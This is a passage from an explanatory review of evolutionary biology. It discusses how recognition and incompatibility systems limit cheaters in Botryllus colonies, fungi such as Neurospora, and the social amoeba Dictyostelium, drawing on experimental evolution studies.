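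Using one gene for both purposes also makes infection more likely, because recognition favours common alleles and so reduces the resistance gene's diversity. This problem can be avoided in the 2023 model, where selection could favour recognition by either the resistance gene or a gene with no other function. While the resistance gene supports recognition, helping spreads, and rare alleles of the second gene spread with it because they occur more often in helpers. The second gene can eventually take over recognition, after which the first is used only against infection. But this happened only when individuals could try many partners, so the model again fits attached animals poorly.

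The best-known evidence for a double role comes from the MHC, which affects both immunity and transplant acceptance in vertebrates. But relatives who share MHC alleles also share many other genes, which weakens this evidence. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment on house mice that separated the effect of the MHC from that of other genes and found that the mice recognised kin by a protein in urine, not by the MHC.

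For *Botryllus*, the hypothesis needs evidence that a colony's fusion alleles affect which infections it gets. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena note that ampullae do not reject other species or objects that they touch. This does not suggest a wider role in defence, but touching another animal is a poor test of resistance to microbes.

### If unlike colonies mate, or matching alleles do harm

A preference for unlike mates could also protect rare alleles, since their carriers would have more acceptable partners. In *Crozier's paradox revisited*, Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 hermaphrodites living in small groups, with five possible recognition alleles in most runs. When mating was random, helping often drove one allele to high frequency. Non-helpers with the same allele then multiplied, and another allele replaced it. When individuals mated with unlike partners and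 such pairs had more offspring, several alleles could persist together.

Diversity depended heavily on the extra offspring of unlike pairs. In the main runs, these pairs had six more offspring than like pairs, and the baseline for an individual that neither gave nor received help was only six. In runs without this bonus where helping required a match at both alleles, diversity disappeared whenever helping spread.

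Some diversity survived without the bonus when colonies needed only one shared allele to fuse, as in *Botryllus*. If half of all alleles in a population are A, three quarters of its members carry at least one copy. A colony can therefore fuse with at least three quarters of the population whether it has two copies of A or one copy and a very rare allele. The rare allele is at no disadvantage when it is paired with a common one, and mating between unlike colonies makes such pairings more frequent. This slows the loss of rare alleles but does not make them spread.

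*Botryllus* seems not to choose mates by fusion type. Holman and colleagues describe the most direct test, in which researchers mixed eggs and sperm from colonies with known alleles. Matching and non-matching crosses produced the same number of offspring, though a preference could still act before eggs and sperm meet.

The same review mentions a more promising lead. Young *Botryllus* colonies with two copies of the same fusion allele die more often than others. The cause might be the fusion gene itself or harmful recessive mutations in neighbouring genes, which recombination rarely separates from it. Either way, rare alleles would have an advantage, because a colony seldom inherits two copies of the same rare allele.

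With 300 equally common alleles and random mating, only one colony in 300 has two copies of the same allele. Even if all of these colonies died, a new allele would gain little advantage. The effect would be larger if relatives often mated, which is plausible where larvae settle near their parents.

### What the *Botryllus* genes can reveal

Balancing selection keeps several alleles in a population. It leaves traces in DNA, such as old variants that persist at sites where a change alters the protein. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena report such traces at 21 codons (three-letter units that specify amino acids) of *fuhc-sec* and five of *fuhc-tm*. There is no strong evidence of such traces in *BHF*.

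This is good evidence that selection has favoured variety at or near the fusion locus. It is little evidence of the cause, because harmful fusion, infection and mating between unlike individuals would all leave similar traces. The traces also build up over many generations, so they cannot be used to tell whether the same selection still operates.

Allele frequencies could provide more evidence, because an advantage for rare alleles should keep frequencies fairly even, apart from chance and local clustering. Fusion rates can reveal uneven frequencies. For example, if one allele makes up 10% of the total, 300 others share the rest equally and colonies mate at random, unrelated colonies fuse about as often as they would with only 84 equally common alleles. Comparing fusion rates with a full count of alleles in one population would therefore help show how even the frequencies are. The published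 estimates come from different populations and methods, so their disagreement is not evidence of uneven frequencies.

None of the four simulation studies could have produced hundreds of types, because each set a smaller maximum in advance. The maximum was five alleles in most runs by Holman and colleagues, ten in the infection model, 50 in the fungal simulation and 100 in most of the work on repeated encounters.

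A rough calculation suggests that harmful fusion could support more alleles. In a population with 300 alleles, a colony with one new allele can fuse with about 0.7% of strangers instead of 1.3%. If a fifth of colonies touch a stranger, and fusion halves a colony's offspring, the new allele raises its carriers' reproductive success by about 0.07%. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when an advantage exceeds 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding colonies. About 750 colonies would therefore be enough to support 300 alleles, provided that new alleles arise often enough to replace those lost by chance.

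The halved output is the weakest part of that calculation, because the Monterey colonies lost less when compared with rejecting pairs, and the preprint by Voskoboynik and colleagues reports a net benefit for relatives. Czaran and colleagues report that fusion in fungi helps small individuals but not large ones. Harmful fusion is still the best candidate explanation for *Botryllus*, because it requires neither a search for partners nor a second function for the gene, but it depends on a level of harm that researchers have not measured well.

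### How to separate the explanations

The explanations predict that carriers of rare alleles should do better at different points in life:

| Explanation | Where carriers of rare alleles should do better |
|---|---|
| Harmful fusion | only among colonies that touch others |
| Infection | also among colonies that grow alone, with the favoured alleles changing over time |
| Unlike mating | in finding mates or at fertilisation |
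| Harm from two copies of one allele | among young colonies, before any contact |
| Repeated encounters | only where larvae or colonies can sample many neighbours |

Researchers would therefore learn most from testing whether colonies with rare alleles still have an advantage when they grow alone. In a natural population with hundreds of alleles, the expected difference is a fraction of a percent and probably too small to measure. Researchers could enlarge it by stocking tanks or isolated docks with colonies that carry only a few alleles between them. If one allele had a frequency of 50% and ten others 5% each, colonies with the common allele could fuse with at least 75% of their neighbours, while colonies with two different rare alleles could fuse with only 19%.

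Such an experiment would need solitary colonies, rejecting pairs and fused pairs, exposed to the same water and pathogens. Using only colonies with two different alleles would rule out harm from carrying two copies of the same allele. Researchers would also need to genotype the offspring, including those fathered by each colony's sperm, which the Monterey study did not count. If fused pairs left fewer offspring in total than rejecting pairs, and rare alleles had no advantage in solitary colonies, harmful fusion would be the likely cause. If fused pairs left more, Crozier's paradox would apply fully to *Botryllus*, and the variety of its fusion alleles would need another explanation.

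## Experimental evolution and incompatibility in fungi

The experiment proposed for *Botryllus* would take several seasons. A faster one is possible with the mould *Neurospora crassa*, which produces new spores within four days. Some of its mutants cannot fuse, so researchers can let populations evolve with and without fusion and compare the results.

*Neurospora* grows as hyphae, microscopic filaments that branch and fuse to form a network called the mycelium. Walls divide the filaments into compartments, but nuclei can pass through pores and travel through much of the colony. Some filaments grow into the air and produce asexual spores, each of which can start a new colony. The others stay in the food and feed the aerial ones. The cheater in *Neurospora* is a nucleus, rather than a cell as in an animal, because nuclei with different mutations share the same filaments and food.

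### From fusion to cell death

When fungal colonies of the same species meet, they usually fuse before any rejection begins. *Regulated cell death in fungi from a comparative immunology perspective* (Daskalov, 2025) describes vegetative incompatibility, the reaction that follows if the colonies do not match. Their proteins mix in the fused cell, and a mismatch at any one of several genes starts the reaction. Plugs close the pores to neighbouring cells. The fused cell then fills with sacs of fluid and builds new cross-walls, and its outer membrane finally bursts. Both colonies survive but are no longer connected. Some strains also reject each other at a distance or on contact, before any cells have fused.

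*Botryllus* colonies can fuse if they share one allele at one locus, but fungi have to match at every recognition gene. Scholtmeijer, Auxier and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic mapping and nuclear interactions of an incompatibility response in Agaricus bisporus*, put the number of these genes at 10 to 15 in the best-studied moulds. The nuclei of these moulds have one copy of each gene, so if ten genes each had two equally common alleles, two unrelated strains would match at all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A fungus can therefore reject nearly all unrelated strains even if no gene has hundreds of variants.

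The alleles of each gene tend to be about equally common in wild populations, and closely related species sometimes share alleles. Daskalov takes both patterns as signs that rare alleles have an advantage, which would counteract Crozier's paradox. As in *Botryllus*, these patterns do not show what causes the advantage.

### A protein that kills on contact

The best-understood mismatch is between *het-S* and *het-s*, two alleles of one gene in the mould *Podospora anserina*. George Rizet described it in 1952, as Wilkinson (2026) recounts in *Regulated Cell Death in Fungi, the Role of Metacaspases and Assay Techniques*. Rizet crossed two incompatible strains and found that offspring with the *s* allele could fuse with either parent. Some of these cultures later became incompatible again, and the change spread through the whole culture.

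The cause is a change in the shape of the HET-s protein. The protein is harmless in its soluble form, but it can also fold into a prion, which makes other copies fold the same way. According to *The expanding scope of amyloid signalling*, every strain with the soluble form eventually acquires the prion, and does so quickly after contact with a strain that already has it.

HET-S differs from HET-s by only a few amino acids. When a strain carrying the HET-s prion fuses with a *het-S* strain, the prion makes one end of HET-S fold to match it. This changes the shape of the other end and exposes a water-repelling segment, which enters the cell membrane. HET-S then forms pores in the membrane, and the cell dies. Seuring, Greenwald and colleagues (2012), in *The Mechanism of Toxicity in HET-S/HET-s Prion Incompatibility*, conclude that the prion itself is not toxic and kills cells only by converting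 HET-S.

The *het-s*/*het-S* pair is poor evidence that rejecting neighbours is useful, because the *het-s* prion can also kill spores that inherit *het-S* after a cross. An allele that kills spores carrying the alternative allele can spread even if rejection brings no benefit.

### What incompatibility keeps out

The evidence that incompatibility protects a colony is strongest for viruses. The chestnut blight fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, has six known incompatibility systems. Daskalov reports that a mismatch at any one of five reduces the spread of a virus between strains, in some cases by 80%, while a mismatch at the sixth has no effect. Researchers who wanted to use the virus against the blight disabled four of the five systems in one strain, which could then pass the virus to a wide range of wild strains. In some systems, disabling one of two linked genes let more virus spread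 even though fused cells still died, so cell death may not be the only barrier.

Incompatibility also protects a colony's resources. A *Neurospora* colony preparing to reproduce sexually puts resources into female structures, which spores of another strain normally fertilise from outside. Some of these spores instead fuse with the colony's ordinary filaments, and their nuclei then use the resources set aside for reproduction. This is called nuclear parasitism and is the fungal counterpart of germ-cell parasitism in *Botryllus*. It succeeds much less often when the two strains are incompatible.

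Vegetative incompatibility can keep a cheater that arises by mutation from spreading to other colonies, but it cannot stop the cheater within its own colony, because the mutant has the same recognition alleles as its neighbours.

### *Neurospora* with and without fusion

In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (2016), Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen tested what happens to such mutants. They started eight lines from a strain that fuses freely and eight from a mutant that cannot fuse. Twice a week they washed the spores out of each tube and moved 1% of them to a fresh tube. About two million spores landed on seven square centimetres of growth medium, so the young colonies touched almost at once. In the fusing lines the colonies merged into a single mycelium, while in the other lines each spore grew into a separate colony whose nuclei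 were all closely related.

Growing back from 1% to 100% after each transfer takes log₂100, or about 6.6, doublings, so 31 transfers amount to roughly 205 rounds of division. By then spore yield had fallen in all eight fusing lines, on average to a third of the ancestor's, but had not changed significantly in the lines that could not fuse.

Every fusing line contained at least one type that produced few spores on its own and at least one that produced as many as the ancestor. The team mixed each type with the ancestor at a ratio of one to nine. All but three of the low-yield types increased their share of the spores, mainly by reducing the ancestor's output rather than raising their own. These are obligate cheaters, because they do badly alone and well in a shared body. Half the offspring from crosses between typical cheaters and a normal strain were cheaters, as expected from a single mutation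 in the nucleus. The cheaters could still act as males but hardly as females, which requires more supporting growth.

To test whether the advantage depended on fusion, the team paired two of the cheaters with a strain that was nearly identical to the ancestor but differed at three recognition genes. Neither cheater then had a significant advantage, but both did better than expected, since on their own they produced only about 1/64 and 1/7 as many spores as the ancestor. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that the cheaters fed on the contents of cells killed by incompatibility, or on enzymes that their neighbours released. Blocking fusion therefore removed most, but perhaps not all, of the benefit of cheating.

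Low-yield types also appeared in three of the lines that could not fuse, and they became more common over ten further transfers:

| Line | Able to fuse | Low-yield types after 31 transfers | After 41 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 28% | 16% |
| 13 | yes | 63% | 100% |
| The other six fusing lines | yes | 15–87% | 5–38% |
| 4 | no | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | no | 12% | 28% |
| 7 | no | 48% | 53% |

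The team did not test whether the types in lines 4, 5 and 7 gained at their neighbours' expense, and the yields of these types differed from the ancestor's only by the less strict of two statistical tests. Still, a type that simply made fewer spores should have become rarer, and these types became more common. Leaked enzymes could explain the increase.

In line 10, the cheater had an advantage when rare but lost ground when common, so it persisted as a minority. In line 13, the cheater did better than its cooperative neighbours at every frequency, and low-yield types eventually took over. The line 13 cheater also produced far more spores on its own than the line 10 cheater did, which may have helped it, but two lines are too few to tell.

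### How the cheaters gain

The same laboratory later sequenced the cheaters' genomes. In *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*, Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues (2021) found that the cheaters in all eight lines had mutations in genes needed for fusion. The mutated gene was *soft* in six lines and *ham-5* or *ham-8* in the other two. Each cheater had about 15 mutations, and about 75 of the fungus's 10,000 genes are known to affect fusion, so chance alone would produce about one such mutation across all eight lines.

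Cheaters that can hardly start a fusion themselves still benefit from fusion because normal filaments fuse with them. The team showed this by mixing normal *Neurospora* with a strain that lacked only *soft*. After one transfer, more than 20% of the spores contained both kinds of nuclei, and the share later rose to as much as 40%. When the team mixed two differently marked *soft* mutants, fewer than 0.2% of the spores contained both kinds of nuclei.

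These mixed spores also help explain why passing through a single cell at every transfer did not protect the fusing lines. A spore with both kinds of nuclei can carry cheaters and cooperators together into the next colony. In a fungus like this, a single-cell bottleneck separates the two only if the cell contains one nucleus or several identical ones.

In ten mixed colonies, the mutant's share of the nuclei fell by an average of 39% as the mycelium grew 25 centimetres. Its share rose when the colonies formed spores, provided that it started below about 60%. Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues infer that filaments rich in normal nuclei tend to fuse and remain in the feeding network, while poorly connected filaments rich in mutant nuclei tend to grow into the air and form spores. The measurements fit this account, but the team tracked the proportions of nuclei in whole colonies, not the fate of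 single filaments.

In direct competition, the mutant became more common only when it made up less than about 30% of the starting spores. Above that, too few normal filaments remained to connect the colony, which broke into patches. Patches with mostly normal nuclei produced more spores, so selection between patches favoured cooperation. This explains why cheaters and cooperators still coexisted in seven of the eight lines, but not the outcome in line 13, where other mutations may have played a role.

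Losing the ability to fuse does not always help a mutant compete. The team tested seven other fusion mutants. All seven produced fewer spores on their own, but only four had an advantage in competition when rare. The *ham-8* mutant did not, even though a *ham-8* mutation had appeared in one of the evolved cheaters. It may have an advantage only when it is rarer than 14%, the frequency at which the team tested it.

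The sequencing also reveals a weakness in the 2016 comparison. The strain that could not fuse had a disabled *soft* gene, so the control lines started with the same defect that produced most of the cheaters in the fusing lines. They could not lose *soft* again, and losing another fusion gene would probably have made little difference. Their steady yield therefore does not show that high relatedness keeps such mutants rare. That yield may also have been low throughout, because *soft* mutants produce few spores on their own. The tests with incompatible partners are better evidence. The 2021 study repeated them with three incompatible strains, and the *soft* mutant did not gain against any of them, although it gained against a compatible strain when rare.

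### Crowded tubes and burnt ground

The two papers differ on how often wild *Neurospora* meets such conditions. Bastiaans and colleagues considered them unlikely. Wild spores disperse, so many colonies should grow alone for a while, and a cheater that grows alone produces few spores. Neighbours from other clones would also usually be incompatible.

Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues point out that *Neurospora* grows mainly after fires. Heat makes its sexual spores germinate, and the young colonies probably cover the bare ground with large numbers of asexual spores. For a season, a burnt site could resemble a crowded tube, with many genetically identical colonies that fuse freely. But a cheater's success would probably end with the season, because its sexual offspring inherit new combinations of recognition alleles and would be incompatible with most of the colonies they need to exploit.

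Both papers base their arguments on a life cycle that has barely been observed in the wild. Biologists could test these arguments directly by counting fusion mutants among the spores at burnt sites early and late in the season. If the later paper is right, the mutants' share should rise during the season and fall back after the next fire.

Such mutants may be common in laboratories. *A Nuclei-Based Conceptual Model of (Eco)evolutionary Dynamics in Fungal Heterokaryons* reports that 2–3% of stock cultures of two *Neurospora* species come to contain more than one kind of nucleus through mutation. A laboratory manual for *Fusarium*, another mould, includes instructions to discard the "degenerate" cultures that appear with repeated transfers. Some of these make no spores and are sterile as females. Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues suspect that many of the odd-looking *Neurospora* mutants in laboratories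 are cheaters that researchers accidentally selected.

### Two kinds of nuclei in one fungus

Mushroom-forming fungi normally live with two kinds of nuclei. Two spores germinate, their young mycelia fuse, and the nuclei from both persist separately. In most species they merge only in the gills of the mushroom, shortly before new spores form. The mycelium is therefore as genetically mixed as a chimera of two unrelated individuals, but the mixture is a regular stage of sexual reproduction. In many of these fungi, each cell has one nucleus of each kind and both divide at the same time, so neither kind can easily outnumber the other.

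A mushroom mycelium still rejects other mycelia of its species. In the button mushroom, *Agaricus bisporus*, growers get much lower yields when they mix strains. Scholtmeijer and colleagues looked for the genes responsible for this rejection. They crossed nuclei from two strains, gave each offspring nucleus a partner, and grew the resulting mycelium next to one with a known pair of nuclei. A blue dye that enters only dead cells showed where the two mycelia had reacted.

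If offspring must match at three genes to be compatible, and have an even chance of matching at each, 12.5% should be compatible. In six tests, between 5.4% and 14.6% were compatible, and only the lowest figure differed significantly from 12.5%. In three of the four tests used for mapping, the genes appeared to lie on chromosomes 4, 6 and 7. The fourth gave no clear result.

Three main genes is therefore a reasonable estimate, but there may be more. One test also found a signal on chromosome 10. When the team replaced single chromosomes in an otherwise constant nucleus, the chromosomes that caused rejection were 4, 6 and 7 with one partner nucleus but 2 and 7 with another. A partner may mask the effect of some recognition genes. The team has not yet identified any of the genes, because the middle parts of these chromosomes rarely recombine and each candidate region is long.

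Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in the roots of about 70% of land plants, have even fewer internal barriers than *Neurospora*. *Mycelial dynamics in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi* (Kokkoris 2025) describes the mycelium as one continuous cell with many nuclei, whose contents can potentially move throughout it. Some strains have two genetically distinct kinds of nuclei, and without cell walls to keep them in pairs, one kind could in principle become more common than the other. Separate but genetically identical mycelia fuse readily in one family, but rarely or not at all in another. If fusion helps cheaters as it does in *Neurospora*, they should be more common in the first family.

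### Mutations in very old fungi

The *Neurospora* cheaters spread within about four months, yet some fungi live for thousands of years. A single individual of *Armillaria gallica*, a fungus that attacks tree roots, covers about 75 hectares of forest in Michigan, according to the data set published with the latest survey. The survey, *Clonal evolution and genome stability in a 2500-year-old fungal individual* (Anderson, Bruhn and colleagues, 2018), combined genetic markers with incompatibility tests to identify which samples belonged to the individual. Anderson and colleagues estimate from its growth rate that it is at least 2,500 years old and weighs about 400 tonnes.

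The team sequenced 15 samples and found only 163 sites that differed among them. Two samples typically differed by about 20 mutations, even when taken a kilometre apart. At an assumed rate of one mutation per ten billion DNA letters per division, 20 mutations correspond to about 1,000 divisions, or one per metre of growth. Fungal cells are microscopic, so either the true rate is much lower or the cells at the growing tips hardly divide.

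The individual's mutation rate per year also looks unusually low. If the lineages of two samples separated near the start of its life, each gained about ten mutations in 2,500 years. In a genome of 100 million bases, that is about 0.04 mutations per billion sites per year, less than a hundredth of the rate in eelgrass. The true rate is higher if the lineages separated later, and the team's filters excluded mutations present in only a small share of a sample's nuclei.

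Fairy-ring mushrooms grow outwards regularly, which makes their cell divisions easier to count. In *Maintenance of High Genome Integrity over Vegetative Growth in the Fairy-Ring Mushroom*, Hiltunen and colleagues (2019) sequenced 40 samples from six individuals of *Marasmius oreades* and estimated 3.8 mutations per trillion sites per division. *Fungal DNA damage repair* gives a usual range for fungi of 100 to 10,000 per trillion sites per generation, the bottom of which is about 26 times higher. The fairy-ring estimate is too low if the cells that lead to new growth divide less often than the team assumed.

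Biologists have proposed several explanations:

- **Few divisions:** the cells at the growing tip may rarely divide, while the cells behind them divide and push the tip forward.
- **Little lasting damage:** the fungi may repair DNA unusually well, and *Armillaria* also lives mostly out of sunlight, which can damage DNA.
- **Unequal sharing of DNA:** copying errors arise in newly made strands, so a tip cell that always kept the old strands would leave most errors behind in its sister cell.

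In an Uppsala University announcement, Hanna Johannesson, who leads the fairy-ring research group, named repair and unequal sharing as the leading candidates. No experiment has yet distinguished between them.

The split-gill mushroom, *Schizophyllum commune*, shows no sign of such protection. Its mutations increased in direct proportion to the length of the mycelium, according to *Rapid Accumulation of Mutations in Growing Mycelia of a Hypervariable Fungus*. If the growing tips had a way to avoid copying errors, the increase should have slowed as the mycelium grew. The mutation rate was about 20 per trillion sites per division, roughly five times the fairy-ring figure but still below the usual range.

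Stability can also depend on life stage. Hiltunen, Ament-Velásquez and colleagues (2022), in *Stage-specific transposon activity in the life cycle of the fairy-ring mushroom*, found that transposons, genetic elements that copy themselves around the genome, multiply in a burst during the brief stage before mating, when the mycelium has only one kind of nucleus. In *Armillaria*, the paired nuclei merge soon after mating and can then separate again, which may produce new combinations of genes within one individual. *Mosaic fungal individuals have the potential to evolve within a single generation* argues that the resulting mosaics could adapt without producing offspring. That variation would come from reshuffling the parents' genes, so it is compatible with a low mutation rate.

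*The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* suggests that selection may have favoured low mutation rates in the fungi that termites farm, because fewer mutations mean fewer cheaters. But a low rate would be useful even without cheaters, because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. It is also a weak defence against cheaters in a very large body. In the growth models, where cheaters have a 10% advantage per round, a mutation rate 26 times lower delays their takeover by only about 34 rounds of division. Restricting the movement of nuclei can be more effective, because it confines a cheater to the part of the mycelium where it arose. Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues note that many fungi have stronger barriers between cells than *Neurospora*.

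## Mixing experiments with social amoebae

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* builds its body from separate cells, which may or may not be related. The amoebae live singly in soil, eat bacteria and reproduce by dividing in two. When food runs out, starving cells release a chemical that attracts their neighbours. According to *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011), about 10,000 cells then gather in a mound, which lengthens into a slug a few millimetres long and crawls towards heat and light. When the slug stops, about a fifth of its cells die and form the stalk of a fruiting body. The others climb the stalk and become spores. An amoeba that stays outside a fruiting body cannot become a spore.

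Because no single-cell stage comes before this body, researchers can set how closely related its cells are by choosing which ones to mix. The species also belongs to a group of organisms that never evolved a permanent body. *Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, 2013) compared 17 lineages in which cells form groups. Nine of the 12 with clonal groups had become permanently multicellular, compared with none of the five whose groups may contain unrelated cells. If clonality made no difference and the lineages were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

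### How researchers measure cheating

To measure cheating, researchers grow two strains separately, mix known numbers of starved cells and let them form fruiting bodies. They label one strain to count its spores. A strain's cheating score is its share of the spores minus its share of the original cells. For example, a strain that supplies 50% of the cells and 58% of the spores has a score of 8 percentage points. Starved cells do not multiply, so a strain cannot raise its score by growing faster.

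Avoiding the stalk can by itself raise a strain's share of the spores by only a limited amount. If a strain supplies half the cells and none of the stalk, and its partner builds a stalk of normal size, using a fifth of all the cells, the strain gets 50/80 of the spores, or 62.5%. If the partner loses only the usual fifth of its own cells, the strain gets 50/90, or 56%.

Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater*, success, distinguish three kinds of cheating:

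| Kind | When the strain is alone | In a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | forms fruiting bodies | allocates cells as usual, but has a partner that puts fewer into spores |
| Facultative | forms fruiting bodies | gets more spores than its behaviour alone predicts |
| Obligate | cannot form working fruiting bodies | produces spores by using its partner's stalk |

Fixed cheating requires no response to the partner. If one strain always turns 85% of its cells into spores and another always turns 75%, the first gets 53% of the spores in an equal mixture. A facultative cheater either turns more of its own cells into spores or causes its partner to turn fewer.

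Only obligate cheaters threaten the fruiting body itself, because a population of them could not form one. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) report in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* that a genetic screen identified over 100 genes whose loss probably causes facultative cheating. Researchers have characterised only one obligate cheater gene, *fbxA*. Cells that lack it (*fbxA*⁻) rarely make spores on their own.

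### Mixtures in the laboratory and in the wild

Cheating is common when researchers mix wild strains. Strassmann, Zhu and Queller (2000), in *Altruism and social cheating in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, found that clones from one field population readily formed chimeras, and half of the mixtures had a clear cheater and victim. *This amoeba is a cheater* (2000), a news report on the experiment, adds that the better cheaters did not favour spores in every situation, which suggests that their cheating is facultative rather than fixed.

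To find out how often different clones meet in nature, Gilbert and colleagues collected wild fruiting bodies, mostly from deer dung at a field station in Virginia, and typed the DNA of 1,039 single spores from 75 fruiting bodies. In 69 of these (92%), all the sampled spores came from one clone, and the other six contained two or three clones. With about 14 spores per body, the team had about a 50% chance of missing a clone that supplied 5% of the spores, but so small a share hardly affects relatedness. The average relatedness within a fruiting body was 0.975, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.52 for amoebae in the same 0.2 grams of soil. Either the cells sort themselves by clone, or they grow in single-clone patches smaller than the soil samples.

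Gilbert and colleagues then calculated which cheaters could spread at this relatedness. Suppose that a rare cheater is in clonal fruiting bodies a fraction *c* of the time and in mixed ones otherwise. In a mixed body it avoids the stalk completely, and in a clonal one it produces a fraction *k* fewer spores than a normal strain. The team assumed that a quarter of the cells usually die as stalk, so a normal cell becomes a spore with probability 0.75. The cheater spreads if

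0.75*c*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *c*) > 0.75

which simplifies to *k* < (1 − *c*)/3*c*. With *c* at 0.92, a cheater that loses more than about 3% of its spores when alone cannot spread. Allowing for sampling error, the team put the upper limit at 16.6%. An obligate cheater loses all or nearly all of its spores, so it is far above either limit.

The team tested this reasoning with *fbxA*⁻. In every mixture, the mutant's share of the spores was larger than its share of the cells, but the total number of spores fell as the proportion of mutants rose. The mutant's overall success is its relative gain multiplied by the total output. This success was higher than that of normal cells fruiting alone when the mutant was rare in the mixture, but lower when it made up more than about 25%.

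That percentage can be interpreted as a relatedness. When a cheater is rare in the whole population, almost all the other cheaters it meets are its relatives, so its relatedness to its group equals the share of cheaters in the group. *Fbx*A⁻ should therefore spread only where relatedness is less than about 0.25, far below the 0.975 found in the wild.

Gilbert and colleagues also looked for obligate cheaters among 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies and found none. Spores from the same body are often copies of one another, so the number of bodies is the safer sample size. With 95 bodies, up to about 3% of wild bodies could still contain obligate cheaters. The search would miss a clone of obligate cheaters growing alone, because it would form no fruiting body, but such a clone would also leave almost no spores. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the same laboratory had found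 no obligate cheaters in more than 2,000 wild clones. The parasitic slime mould that Buss found belongs to a different *Dictyostelium* species.

### Evolution at low relatedness

A mutant made in the laboratory shows what would happen if such a cheater arose, but not how readily one arises. In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity in Dictyostelium*, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) tested this by experimental evolution. They started 24 lines from one clone. In each of 31 rounds, they let the amoebae multiply and form fruiting bodies, mixed the spores thoroughly, and moved a million of them to a new plate. The cells were nearly identical across the genome, but mixing separated each new mutant from its descendants, so relatedness at the mutated gene was close to zero.

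After about 290 cell generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could not form fruiting bodies, and in one line 69% could not. Cheaters thus evolved from a single starting clone, as in the fusing *Neurospora* lines of Bastiaans and colleagues.

Walker and colleagues later sequenced the 24 lines. The gene *grlG* had 15 different mutations across more than half of the lines, whereas the 28 other genes with single-letter changes each had only one such change. Repeated mutation of the same gene is strong evidence of selection. Among the *grlG* mutations, only those in the first half of the gene were associated with failure to form fruiting bodies.

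The advantage of losing *grlG* seems to come from cheating in the multicellular stage rather than from better feeding. Earlier work had linked the gene to the detection of bacteria, so Walker and colleagues tested the feeding explanation with lines that they moved to fresh food every 48 hours, before fruiting bodies could form. After 30 rounds, clones that could not fruit had hardly increased. The comparison with the 2011 experiment is not exact, because these lines descended from wild strains instead of the laboratory strain used then.

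Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also estimated how often mutation produces obligate cheaters. They grew 90 lines and repeatedly restarted each from one amoeba picked at random, so selection could hardly remove harmful mutations. After almost a thousand generations per line, or about 90,000 in total, all 90 lines could still form fruiting bodies, so mutation probably produces obligate cheaters less than once per 30,000 cell divisions.

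A rough calculation shows that this result is compatible with the rapid spread of cheaters in the mixed lines. If a new obligate cheater gains 25% in each round by avoiding the stalk, a mutation rate of one per 84,000 divisions would produce the observed average of 31% after 31 rounds of about 9.4 divisions each. At that rate, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all 90 single-cell lines would keep their fruiting bodies.

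The researchers calculated that amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before cheating became a problem. A body the size of a blue whale needs fewer than 60 rounds of division, so a whale-sized colony of amoebae should be safe. This does not mean that a whale is equally safe from cancer. *Fbx*A⁻ gains its advantage when the amoebae form spores, and Gilbert and colleagues found no significant difference in growth between mutant and normal cells. A cancer cell can gain an advantage at every division, which in the growth models makes a much larger difference over the same number of rounds.

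### Strains that won without cheating

Even at low relatedness, cheating does not always decide which strains succeed. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness in a social amoeba*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains in equal numbers and let them compete for ten rounds of fruiting. They started 12 populations at 500 spores per plate, where neighbouring amoebae were mostly clonemates, and 12 at 50,000, where different strains met more often. Relatedness within fruiting bodies was 0.82 at the low density and 0.31 at the high density.

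One strain, QS49, dominated all 12 high-relatedness populations. In all 12 low-relatedness populations, it coexisted with two others, QS45 and QS14. Such consistent results rule out chance as the main cause. But when the team mixed each winner with the five losing strains, no winner increased its share of the spores, and all three tended to lose slightly. The other two winners also cheated QS45, yet it persisted at low relatedness.

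The winners produced more spores when alone, began forming fruiting bodies sooner, or both. These traits help explain why they beat the other five strains, but not why QS45 and QS14 did well only at low relatedness. Density may have mattered too, since the sparse populations went through about 20 divisions per round and the dense ones about 13. Saxer and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the difference, because the strains grew at similar rates and the five losers were rarer in the dense populations, even though those populations went through fewer divisions.

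The results are compatible with those of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues. Saxer and colleagues compared strains that could all fruit alone, whereas the 2011 experiment ran long enough for mutants that could not fruit alone to arise and spread. At the mutation rate in the calculation above, obligate cheaters would have made up only about 0.5% of the dense populations after ten rounds. The 2010 experiment shows that a strain's success at low relatedness is poor evidence that it cheats. It also shows that cheating need not put a strain at a disadvantage, because QS49 cheated QS45 and still won at high relatedness.

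### Shorter stalks

Obligate cheaters may have a disadvantage even when they find partners. Medina and colleagues mixed a wild strain with EC2, an obligate cheater that evolved from it in the laboratory, and measured about 50 fruiting bodies. Stalks averaged about 1.6 millimetres without cheaters, and each additional 10 percentage points of EC2 shortened them by 0.134 millimetres. With equal numbers of both strains, stalks were therefore about 40% shorter.

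This pattern also suggests that EC2 cheats by putting its own cells into spores without making its partner compensate by forming more of the stalk. Stalks became shorter across the whole range of mixtures. If EC2 forced its partner's cells into the stalk, stalks should have stayed at full length until cheaters made up about 80% of the mixture, because the other 20% could still build a normal stalk.

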